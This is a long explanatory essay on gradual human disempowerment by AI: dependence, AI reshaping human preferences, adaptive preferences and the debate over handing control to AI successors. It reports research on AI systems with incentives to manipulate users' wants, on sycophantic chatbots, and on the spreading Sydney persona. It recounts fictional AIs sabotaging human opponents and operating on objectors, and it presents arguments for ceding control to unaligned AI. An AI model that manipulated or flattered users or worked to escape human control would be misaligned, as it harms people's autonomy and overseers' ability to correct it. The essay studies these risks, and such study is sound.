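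Skorburg's opening example is Waymo, whose driverless cars started within marked areas of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and laid out in a grid and the weather was reliably sunny. The cars have now driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people have on the same roads. The example is fairly reassuring, because Waymo chose easy roads that already existed and used the data from them to train its cars for harder ones, so the cars did most of the adapting. Offices could easily end up adapting to AI instead, because redesigning a form or a procedure is far cheaper than redesigning a street. The town's hourly reports were a change of this kind.

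Most companies haven't become very dependent on AI. Skorburg cites a study by Pan and colleagues of AI agents that companies were using or piloting. Among the deployed agents they could measure, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Those people are a safeguard only while they understand the work well enough to notice a mistake.

### People have always depended on technology

Few people in a modern city could grow their own food or purify their own water. A long power cut would kill people, but few would say that electricity has taken over. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet, which transformed society and are still considered normal. On this view, growing dependence on AI is a normal result of the technology's success.

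The objection is right about dependence in general. People have gained enormously from giving up skills they no longer needed, and a society that insisted on keeping the ability to do everything by hand would be very poor. Jedlička also borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Different countries and professions could make different decisions about AI, and any that regretted their choice could then learn from the others.

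AI, unlike electricity, could replace the people who restore service after a failure. When the power fails, engineers still know how a grid works and officials still decide which hospitals to reconnect first. If AI did this work, a single failure would remove both the service and the means of restoring it. A country might also have to rely on its AI systems for advice on how to manage without them.

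Fan makes a related point about education. When earlier machines took over routine work, schools prepared the next generation for more demanding work that machines couldn't do. Students can now hand much of that work to AI too. In 574,740 student conversations with an AI assistant, the mental tasks students delegated most were creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%). If students stopped learning to do these things, society would lose its usual way of recovering from technological change. AI could also speed up that recovery by teaching people who have no human teacher, and the trials with hints and feedback suggest it can do this well.

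People can depend on AI and still be in charge, much as a hospital depends on electricity, as long as the systems change their goals when people tell them to. Dependence becomes part of a gradual takeover when people can neither withdraw the systems nor change what the systems do.

### Suppliers, drills and reserves

The cheapest protection against dependence is being able to change supplier. A council that keeps its data in a standard format, and can move it to another company's system within a month, is safe from one company's bankruptcy or price rises. It can also get changes it wants by threatening to leave. Being able to switch would not help the council return the work to people, or protect it from a fault shared by all the competing systems.

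Drills address that problem by testing what happens without the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a "Day Without Internet", when staff run essential services manually. A similar day without AI would directly measure how much worse services run without it, and give staff some practice. A single day could show whether staff can keep the water running, but would be too short to show whether they can draw up next year's budget. The drill would also be hard to justify in a hospital if it were likely to harm patients.

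A reserve of trained people would last longer than a day. In the bridge example, a country that wanted to keep enough inspectors for the urgent 30% of work would start with 300. Since 6% leave each year and the work grows by 4%, it would have to train 30 newcomers in the first year, compared with 100 to maintain the full workforce. A decade later, the reserve would need about 44 newcomers a year. The reserve would cost less than the full workforce, but its members would stay skilled only if they regularly inspected bridges without AI, which means paying for slower work. Competition would discourage private companies from doing this, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

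Some safeguards apply to the AI systems themselves. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend *bounded autonomy*, which limits what AI in critical infrastructure may do without human oversight. Developers could also design assistants that give trainees hints first and answers later. This takes little work, since Bastani and colleagues only had to change the instructions and guardrails for the same model, but impatient users may prefer an assistant that simply answers.

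An expert essay published by Imagining the Digital Future proposes that schools preserve "minimum viable independence" by teaching critical reading, numeracy, argument and sustained reasoning. People with these skills could better judge an AI system's advice and learn a specialist job faster. But they still couldn't inspect a bridge without specialist training, so general education can't replace a reserve of specialists.

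## How AI could change what people want

Keeping human bridge inspectors in reserve helps only while somebody still wants people to inspect bridges. Votes, shares and alternative suppliers likewise help people get what they want, but don't stop AI from changing what they want. If people came to want whatever AI systems already provided, they could keep all these powers and see no reason to use them.

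In the debate about AI, *preference change* means that the systems people use to satisfy their wants end up altering those wants. The everyday meaning is broader and includes the influence of friends, teachers and advertisers.

### Which preferences count

If a company rewards an AI system for satisfying people, the system can earn the reward by giving people what they want, or by making them want something that is easier to provide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for junk food. She later asks it for fast food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her of them. Alice ends up truly content, but in a way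 that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

Standard models of decision-making score every action with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead write the function as R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including their preferences and beliefs. The AI system's actions can change θ and therefore the scores of later actions.

In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and the system acts ten times, the better option depends on which of Bob's preferences count.

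| Preferences that count | Total for always showing conspiracies | Total for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | +800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

If we score each moment by Bob's view at the time, changing him is worthwhile from the third round on, when the running total first rises above zero. If we use only his final view, changing him is worthwhile even if there is just one round, because the changed Bob scores everything.

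Carroll and colleagues think existing training methods resemble two rules that reward an AI for changing what people want. The first rule scores each moment by the person's reaction at that moment, much as recommender systems learn from clicks. The second scores everything by the person's final view. Chatbot training is closer to this rule, because developers often use ratings from people who judge a reply after reading it. Both comparisons require simplifications, and what someone wants has little time to change when they rate a single reply.

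Counting only Bob's original preferences would fix them in place. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would do best by keeping him one and converting him back if he changed his mind. This rule can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that counted only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

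We can't determine which rule is right from the scores alone. A child might hate her first piano lesson and love all the later ones. Her scores could be identical to Bob's, yet most parents would be glad that the teacher persisted. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome.

Making systems plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a long campaign of persuasion, but it may favour clickbait, which wins a click now but loses the user's trust later. The problem is more general for systems that plan far ahead. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which a person can change once and never change back. They prove that a system that scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment will always bring about the change if it plans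 far enough ahead and the person's average score after the change would be higher than any average they could reach without it.

They compare eight rules in all and find that each either permits unwanted influence or forbids too much. The most cautious rule lets a system act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied with the result as with no action, which in Bob's case means doing nothing. They are still fairly optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. Their argument is only about incentives, and experiments are needed to find out how far AI systems can change people.

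### Reverse adaptation

People's wants can also change when no system benefits from changing them. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner called the adjustment of human ends to fit the available means *reverse adaptation*. In reverse adaptation, people who already have a tool revise their goal until the tool serves it well, although they usually think of themselves as choosing a goal first and then finding a tool for it. Winner was writing about large technical systems, whose managers may look for a mission that matches what the system can do and promote the needs it meets.

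Suppose a school wants its pupils to write well and buys an AI system to mark their essays. The system judges grammar and structure reliably but is erratic about originality, so parents complain about the originality marks. The school removes originality from its marking guide and the complaints stop. Ten years later, parents compare schools by their marks for structure. Young teachers who grew up with the guide think of good writing as well-organised writing, though nobody has tried to persuade them of this.

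In Paul Christiano's "going out with a whimper" scenario, many people sense a gap between what is measured and what they want, but they can't close it. In reverse adaptation, people come to want what is measured, so both the gap and their unease about it disappear.

Reverse adaptation is hard to tell apart from learning. The parents, for example, might have learned that originality in a twelve-year-old's essay matters less than they thought. Whether their new wants are worse than the old ones is a separate question. Winner's idea explains how wants could change without any manipulation, in which case rules against manipulative AI would not prevent the change. It doesn't predict how fast or how far wants will change.

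### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from individuals to culture, by which they mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They treat these as competing to spread, somewhat as genes do. Until now, an idea could survive only if people held it and passed it on. Useful ideas, such as recipes or ways to settle quarrels, helped the communities that held them thrive. Harmful ideas could also spread, but if they damaged a community badly enough, it would lose out to others and the ideas would disappear with it.

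The Shakers, a Christian sect that grew in the United States in the 19th century, show how this limit works. They required celibacy, so they depended on converts and adopted children, and today only a handful remain. The limit would be weaker if an idea had another way to spread. Suppose a harmful movement has 1,000 members, and each year it loses 20% of them and recruits one newcomer for every ten members. It shrinks by 10% a year and has about 350 members after a decade. If AI systems also recruit 100 people a year for it, it stays at 1,000 despite the harm to its members.

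Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to loosen the limit because it could take over every role people play in culture. AI systems could create ideas, pass them on and choose which ones to repeat. Ideas would then spread partly because they were easy for AI systems to understand and transmit. AI could also speed up the process, leaving people less time to develop what the paper calls cultural antibodies, such as the wariness most people learned to feel about spam.

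The old limit never protected people much. It worked on whole communities, often over generations, and some ideologies have survived long enough to lead people to commit genocide. Losing it would therefore matter most for ideas that would previously have destroyed their own followers. For milder ideas, the change in speed is probably more important.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which argues that AI is changing the variety of ideas, how people pass them on and which ones survive. The clearest example of new variety comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, playing one move that it estimated a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but they improved sharply after that match. Players copied AlphaGo's moves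 and also developed new ones, unlike either AlphaGo's or their own earlier moves. This case is encouraging because contact with AI made human culture more inventive.

Experiments suggest that people keep what they learn from machines only under some conditions. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), researchers set up 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight members. In half of them, three members of the first generation were machines. The machines' strategies persisted among people when people rarely discovered them on their own but could easily learn and teach them. In an earlier experiment, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people copied an AI system's better strategy, but those who came after them did not. Both experiments tested problem-solving strategies, so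 they provide little evidence about whether people would adopt a machine's goals.

In 2025, Laurito, Kulveit and colleagues tested whether language models favor AI-written text by asking them to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers and films. In each pair, a person had described one item and a language model had described the other. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did. If AI agents did much of the world's shopping and reading, this bias would reward people for letting AI write on their behalf. This is evidence about models' preferences, however, and the effect on what people want would depend on how many choices they delegated to AI.

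A pattern that spreads easily through AI systems may already exist. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can now make models from other companies behave like Sydney. The harm has been slight, and companies usually train their products not to behave this way, so the example also shows developers stopping an unwanted pattern.

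In a milder scenario, human culture might flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. People could likewise make more music and films than before but have little effect on what the next generation values.

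### What people let AI judge for them

Some of these changes would begin in private conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with the assistant Claude in about a week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. Two of the researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

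Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which risked distorting a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. That would still be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

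The conversations about moral judgement bear most directly on what people want. Users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. In the cases the researchers flagged, Claude often gave a firm verdict when it could have helped users work out their own view, and few users disagreed with it. Others asked Claude to write complete messages to a partner or relative, and some regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

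The researchers found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. They found no case in which a user's value judgements had clearly become distorted. But they examined each conversation separately, so they could recognise such a change only if the user mentioned it in that conversation. Someone whose values had shifted over a year of conversations might not know it and probably wouldn't mention it.

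In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often by expressing regret. Training on the raw ratings could therefore reward the behaviour that Carroll and colleagues worry about.

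The actual training tools looked less worrying. Developers often use a *preference model*, which predicts how much people will like a reply, to decide which replies to reinforce. The researchers wrote 360 test prompts that invited Claude to take over users' judgement, and used a preference model to score its replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how common harmful ones were.

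Experiments on *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily, can show cause and effect more clearly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. After eight exchanges, those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

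In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, it made no significant difference whether people thought the flattery came from an AI or a person. So the problem is flattery in general, which AI supplies more readily than most friends do. The experiments measured these effects after a single interaction, so they show that flattery can change someone's opinion of one quarrel, but not whether it changes what the person wants from friends or advisers a month later.

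### Use, liking and lasting change

To show that AI has lastingly changed what people want, researchers would have to compare people who had used AI with similar people who had not, and find that their wants still differed some time after the use ended. Heavy use isn't sufficient evidence, because people may be satisfying a want they always had. High ratings aren't either, because people can enjoy something without wanting more of it.

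Some experiments have measured people's choices directly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI system became more likely to choose AI over a person the next time. They benefited more from AI support than from human support only when they had chosen it, but their preferences shifted towards AI even when they hadn't chosen it. This suggests that people could come to prefer AI without finding it better. These were short laboratory experiments, and participants made their next choice immediately after the conversation, so their answers may reflect what was fresh in their minds. To look for a more lasting shift, the researchers also ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI, in which they randomly assigned people to talk with AI every day about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

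*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that repeated flattery from a chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. Participants talked with an assigned chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks and answered questions every week. This is better evidence of a real change in preferences than any single conversation can give, because people who find friends tiring have a reason to see less of them. Still, three weeks is short, and the feeling might fade once people stop using the chatbot.

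Surveys can cover longer periods but are worse at showing causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the characters more for companionship later had less contact with people, which predicted lower well-being. But participants had chosen to use the service themselves, so people whose friendships were already weakening may have sought out AI companions. The researchers also had to correct statistically for the 63% who did not return. Of the 439 who returned, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether.

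People can become attached to AI. Some of the Claude users in *Who's in Charge?* treated it as a romantic partner, with a name and an anniversary, and wrote files to preserve its personality between conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Users campaigned publicly to get GPT-4o back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

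The campaign is good evidence that some people valued GPT-4o intensely and that withdrawing a model may hurt a company, but it is weak evidence that the model changed what people wanted. Many of them may have wanted patient companionship for years before they found it. Customers have also fought for products that nobody suspects of reshaping their values. In 1985, for example, they persuaded Coca-Cola to bring back its original recipe. Users' attachment also didn't stop OpenAI from eventually withdrawing GPT-4o.

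The experiments provide evidence that AI can shift people's judgement, and their choice between AI and other people, in the short term. There is much less evidence that such changes last for months, and none of the experiments shows a change in a whole society's values. Small effects on each person could still add up if they shifted hundreds of millions of people in the same direction, because each person would have fewer friends who had not changed.

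### Who controls demand

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that culture would escape human control even if AI produced nearly all of it. As long as people have most of the money, AI companies must make things that people choose. Some people will fall for culture that exploits their weaknesses, but they will visibly do badly and lose status. Those who choose culture that helps them will flourish, and others, including the next generation, will copy them. An ideology in favour of human extinction would also have to overcome people's strong desire to stay alive. Davidson adds that this argument is not conclusive.

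Kulveit replied that the objection treats people's preferences as given, as economists often do, when culture largely forms them. Whoever produces most of the culture would therefore shape the demand that is supposed to control it. Kulveit argued that wealth does not protect people from ideas that are bad for them, citing political discussion on the social network X, where anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money influence users more than ten million times richer.

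Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture, and so would still control what shaped their preferences. This is only partly reassuring, because the owner of an entertainment company may want attention to sell to advertisers, regardless of how that affects the audience. If companies compete for the same audience, an owner who worries about what the audience will want in the long term may lose customers to one who doesn't. Competition could then change what people want in ways nobody chose, even if people were in charge of every company.

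A commenter on Davidson's post gives a better reason for optimism. The commenter suggests that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because no writer who flattered aristocrats was nearly as witty. AI would end that scarcity of talent. Even if only 1% of AI-made content defended human interests, it could be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and people could choose it if they found its message more appealing. The volume of content on each side would then matter much less than Kulveit's reply implies. But people would still have to come across that 1%. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that recommender systems already influence what people see and tend to favour whatever holds their attention.

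Davidson's copying mechanism works best when harm is quick and obvious and affects some people more than others. If a man loses his job because he talks to an AI companion all night, his friends will take it as a warning. Slower harms are harder to learn from. Smoking became less common in many rich countries once people understood the harm it did, but that took decades of research and campaigning, even though researchers could compare smokers with people who had never smoked. If nearly everyone in a generation confided mainly in AI, they would have few people to copy who lived differently.

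Copying also depends on agreement about what flourishing looks like, and that standard is part of culture. Someone with two close friends and no AI companion might seem enviable to one generation and neglected to the next. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for cultural changes that ruin people's lives by their existing standards, while Kulveit's is stronger when the standards themselves slowly drift. Communities that used little AI could make such a drift easier to see if other people still took their way of life seriously.

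Davidson also gives the best version of the opposing case, in which people prefer AI that flatters them and supports their political side, so companies gradually stop offering AI that is truthful about awkward subjects. A minority still wants honest advice, but everyone else takes the minority's warnings as insults. Davidson finds this coherent but not very likely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. The flattery experiments make the carry-over less certain, because models that answer checkable questions correctly also told people what they wanted to hear about their quarrels.

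## Whether a comfortable handover of control is a loss

A generation after AI systems begin running a country, its people could be healthy, busy and pleased with their lives, with hardly anyone wanting to take back the work of government. Since nobody would be complaining, it would be hard to say who had lost anything. Whether they had depends on how far we can trust their contentment, and on whether governing themselves was worth something even if it made them no happier.

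### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are too green to eat. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to argue against judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox from the grapes does it no harm, because it no longer wants them. But it stopped wanting them only because it expected never to get them. Elster used the term *adaptive preference* for a want that has adjusted to a person's remaining options.

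Adapting is different from learning. Elster's fox would have learned something if it had tasted the grapes and found them sour. Instead, it changes its mind without noticing, to escape the discomfort of wanting something it can't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes Elster's description of this as a "blind psychic process".

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried about people who had never expected anything better. Sen observed that someone ill and underfed can still report being happy after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Nussbaum described Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum concluded that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

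The residents of the invented town could still attend council meetings but stopped going because they had found something quicker, so they were not like the fox. Their grandchildren, who have never seen a meeting, would be closer to the people Sen and Nussbaum had in mind.

### Three tests of a contented citizen

Suppose Ana is 20, grew up in a country run by AI, and does not want to vote on its taxes or laws. Philosophers have distrusted preferences like hers mainly because of how they arose, because she might not endorse them on reflection, or because she may have lost better options.

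Like most people's belief in democracy, Ana's preference came from an upbringing she didn't choose, so an unchosen origin can't be enough to discredit a preference. On Elster's account, hers is adaptive only if she stopped wanting a say, or never started, because she couldn't have one. One way to check would be to give Ana and her neighbours full charge of their town's budget for a few years. If they then refused to give it up, their earlier indifference was probably adaptive. If they gave it back with relief, it probably wasn't, although they might just be out of practice.

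Reflection is an easier test to pass. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a want is truly someone's own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife seems to pass this test, even though she wears what her husband likes, moves cities for his career and counts her own interests as less important than his, all without inner conflict. Ana would seem to pass too, and she would do much of her reflecting with an AI adviser. Andrea Westlund proposes a more demanding test, in which people must be able to answer to others for their commitments. Ana could try to justify her country's arrangements to a visitor from a country that people still govern, as long as one exists.

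The remaining test concerns Ana's options rather than her state of mind, so an outsider could apply it more easily. Marina Oshana holds that autonomous people must have actual power over decisions that shape the direction of their lives. Ana can choose among a thousand careers and hobbies, but she can't choose to live under a human government. Yet every society makes some ways of life unavailable, and few people think it unjust that nobody can be a medieval knight any more. So the test works only if we already know which options matter.

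Serene Khader accepts this, and argued in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009) that there are deep problems with treating adaptive preferences as a failure of autonomy. Khader later defined a want as adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in better ones. Ana is safe, educated and well fed. If basic flourishing means only that, her want isn't adaptive. If it includes a share in political decisions, as Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities does, her want may well be adaptive. We therefore can't use the concept of adaptive preference to settle whether people need to govern themselves, because we have to answer that question before we can apply the concept.

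Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, reports Khader's warning that observers may also mistake a practical obstacle for a state of mind, overlook a deliberate trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. For example, the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India live in seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and movement, but they also value the standing it gives them. It would be presumptuous to call them dupes when they can describe so clearly what they give up. Ana's contentment would likewise deserve more weight if she could explain what people gave up when they stopped governing.

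### Machines, humanoids and cattle

Two classic stories and an analogy describe people who are looked after but have no control. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four Machines advise the regions of a peaceful and prosperous world. Then small problems appear, such as a canal in Mexico that falls two months behind and a mercury mine that produces less than it should. Stephen Byerley, the world's Co-ordinator, asks the regional leaders about these problems, and none of them is worried. The leader of the Tropic Region insists that the Machine is only a convenience and "we could do without it, if we had to". The leader of Europe compares her region to Greece under Roman rule, which was "a sort of death, but it was restful".

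Byerley suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, who oppose the Machines, are ignoring the Machines' advice, and he plans to outlaw the group. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin has another explanation. The Machines must not allow humanity to come to harm, and they have concluded that humanity would be harmed by losing them. They are therefore causing the small failures themselves, to push their opponents out of important jobs. The canal's engineer, who had protested that the Machine's answer was different the first time, was probably right.

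Byerley asks whether mankind has lost its say in its future. According to LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict*, Calvin replies that people were always at the mercy of economic and social forces they didn't understand, and that the Machines at least understand them. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks people used to be fully in charge. But people can study impersonal forces, such as those that cause recessions, and gradually learn to influence them, whereas the Machines would block any such attempt, for example by getting the people behind it demoted.

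In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids, finds a new showroom full of sleek black humanoids. Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One of them offers him a free trial and says that humanoids have already eliminated unhappiness on many other planets. They keep their promise by forbidding anything dangerous, exciting or new. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* explains that the humanoids perform brain surgery on anyone who objects, removing the urge to resist and any memory of having resisted.

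Troynovant points out that the two stories start from nearly the same rules. The results differ because Asimov's Machines protect humanity as a whole and mostly leave people's private lives alone, while the humanoids protect each person from every risk. A well-meant instruction to keep people from harm is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom they would have left. A survey on one of Williamson's planets would also find almost perfect satisfaction, but reported satisfaction proves little when whoever provides it can alter the people reporting it.

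Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost all influence to cattle, which they consider absolutely disempowered even when well fed. This makes sense because cattle can't secure their own food and eat well only as long as feeding them suits the farmer. People could be worse off in one respect, since the farmer needs the cattle but AI may not need people. Working horses may be a closer comparison, because people kept far fewer of them once they had tractors.

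| Case | Welfare | Consent | Can they reverse it? | Do they know the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Machines | Peace and plenty | To advice, but not to rule | No | No |
| Williamson's humanoids | Comfort without risk | To a free trial | No | Not after surgery |
| Well-fed cattle | Enough food | None | No | No |

### Changing one feature at a time

These cases are hard to learn from because several things are wrong in each of them. A better starting point is a country where nothing is wrong. Its AI government keeps people healthy and free and answers every question truthfully. The people voted for it, and they could vote it out and manage without it. This arrangement isn't a takeover, because people can undo it.

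Now suppose only welfare changes, and the hospitals get worse. Citizens suffer, but they are still in control, because they find out and replace the system.

If only consent is missing, whether the handover is a loss depends on whether people can still end it. The grandchildren of the original voters never agreed to the arrangement, but few people alive today agreed to their country's constitution either. If they can end the arrangement and choose not to, that is a reasonable substitute for having been asked. Consent at the start is worth much less if people cannot withdraw it later, as in Underhill's free trial.

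If people lost only the ability to reverse the handover, their daily lives would at first stay the same. The loss would affect them once hospitals got worse, or a new generation wanted something the system wasn't providing. Someone who cares only about welfare will see it as the loss of a safeguard, which would be nearly worthless if the system were certain never to fail, but someone who values self-government will think people have lost something important even before anything goes wrong.

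Without truthfulness, the other three features become unreliable. Citizens may keep the legal power to dismiss the system but never learn that they have a reason to. Their consent is based on false information, and their reports of how well they are doing may be wrong. Asimov's world has this problem, and Byerley learns of it only because Calvin works it out.

### The case for handing over

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI must be bad. Davidson argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so refusing to let aligned and more capable AI systems decide could be a "grave mistake". Kulveit and colleagues warned that institutions might come to see human decision-making as an inefficiency or a security risk. Davidson thinks that view would be reasonable, and asks readers to imagine a 10-year-old making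 big decisions.

Davidson also argues that a handover could increase people's effective control. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes *power to* achieve things from *power over* others, which helps explain Davidson's claim. A patient whose AI doctor cures her cancer gains power to live as she wants, even if she can't follow or overrule its reasoning. If that happened throughout society, people could get far more of what they wanted while AI systems had power over nearly everything.

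Davidson's argument assumes strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned, so much of the disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about whether anyone could obtain that evidence and whether people facing competition could wait for it. Davidson also suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. 80,000 Hours accepts that a happy society under benevolent AI could look like a utopia, but is more concerned about an unintended handover that few people would endorse.

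### AI systems as successors

Davidson's argument is about what would be good for people. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, adds that the AI systems themselves may matter. In posts from 2024 collected in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he argues that AI systems will probably be conscious on many physicalist theories, which hold that consciousness depends only on physical processes, and that they will share many human concepts because they learn from human writing. He would therefore give even unaligned systems some control of the future, just as people give it to children who don't share all their values.

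In a January 2025 comment on a forum post about the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett compared humanity to the aristocrats whom Millidge had used as a warning. Barnett argued that individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off when their class declined, and that most other people gained. People could similarly trade with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs, and live on property and investments as pensioners do.

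Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what it would mean for this to happen lawfully if people had also lost their influence over the law and the use of force. Barnett replied that each of us is already helpless against the rest of society, yet most of us don't live in fear, because the law protects us. This is a fair description of life now, but people support those laws partly because each of them needs the same protection. AI systems might need property law among themselves without needing it to cover people. Turner was unconvinced, and asked whether chimpanzees could have kept people out of their habitat by making a law. Turner also expected AI systems to manage capital better than people and so eventually own all of it. Mowshowitz thinks people would be unlikely to survive a voluntary handover for long.

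Even if Barnett is wrong about how people would fare, AI successors could still have value. Total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest sum of well-being, has no built-in preference for humans. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argues that on this view, research to align AI could be roughly neutral in value, because it is unclear whether unaligned systems would produce less consciousness than aligned ones. He finds such research much more clearly beneficial on two other moral views. Other commenters pointed out to Barnett that many people who worry about AI are not strict utilitarians. Such people can accept that an AI civilisation would have some value and still think it wrong for it to displace people without their consent.

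### Reasons to keep control

Self-government is the most direct reason to refuse even a competent guardian. The comparison with a 10-year-old supports temporary guardianship, because parents are supposed to prepare children to decide for themselves. Adults usually keep the right to manage their money even when they manage it badly. Davidson would answer that what matters is whether decisions are good for people, or what they would have wanted. On that view a perfect guardian takes nothing from people, but it does take something if making their own decisions is part of a good life. No experiment could settle this, and reasonable people disagree about how much comfort would make up for the loss.

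One compromise would be to let AI make decisions while people keep the right to take back control. That works only while people can realistically use the right. As discussed earlier under lock-in, taking back control can become harder every year even if the law stays the same.

Irreversibility is also a reason to wait. Replying to Barnett in 2024, a commenter named emre kaplan argued that raising the chance of a utopia by 2 percentage points matters far more than reaching it 10 years sooner. Whether that is right depends on how far ahead we look. Suppose a handover today has a 90% chance of going well, one in 10 years has a 92% chance, and only the years after a successful handover count. Over 1,000 years, waiting gives about 911 good years on average, compared with 900 for acting now. Over 50 years, waiting gives about 37 and acting now gives 45. Waiting is better if we look more than 460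 years ahead.

This helps explain why Barnett is less willing to wait: Barnett gives considerable weight to people alive today, many of whom could die of diseases that AI might have cured. Barnett also objected that the same caution would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. Another commenter replied that delaying it might have been right if people could have used the time to learn something, since nobody knew in advance that it would go well. The figures above assume that people would learn enough in 10 years to improve the odds, which is far from certain.

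Because it is uncertain whether AI systems have experiences, people could make two different mistakes. They could wrong enormous numbers of AI systems by keeping them as tools when they do have experiences. They could also let AI systems without experiences replace humanity, which could leave a future full of activity with nobody to enjoy it. People could correct the first mistake later, though not for the systems already harmed. After the second, there might be nobody left to correct it. This difference favours protecting AI systems from possible mistreatment before giving them votes or control of resources. It doesn't justify refusing them a share of power forever, regardless of what people learn about their minds.

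People's views about successors may also become less trustworthy as AI spreads. Davidson finds it much more plausible that some people would keep their power, but also sketches the strongest case that everyone would lose it. In that scenario, people who profit from handing over control come to favour AI rights and to believe that AI should succeed humanity, because these views justify what they are already doing. They let AI systems spend resources on projects that are worthless even by human standards, and ask, "who am I to judge?" Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the handover was right. But their views could still be true, and people who would rather keep control also find it convenient to believe that they should.

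## Whether people would notice and resist

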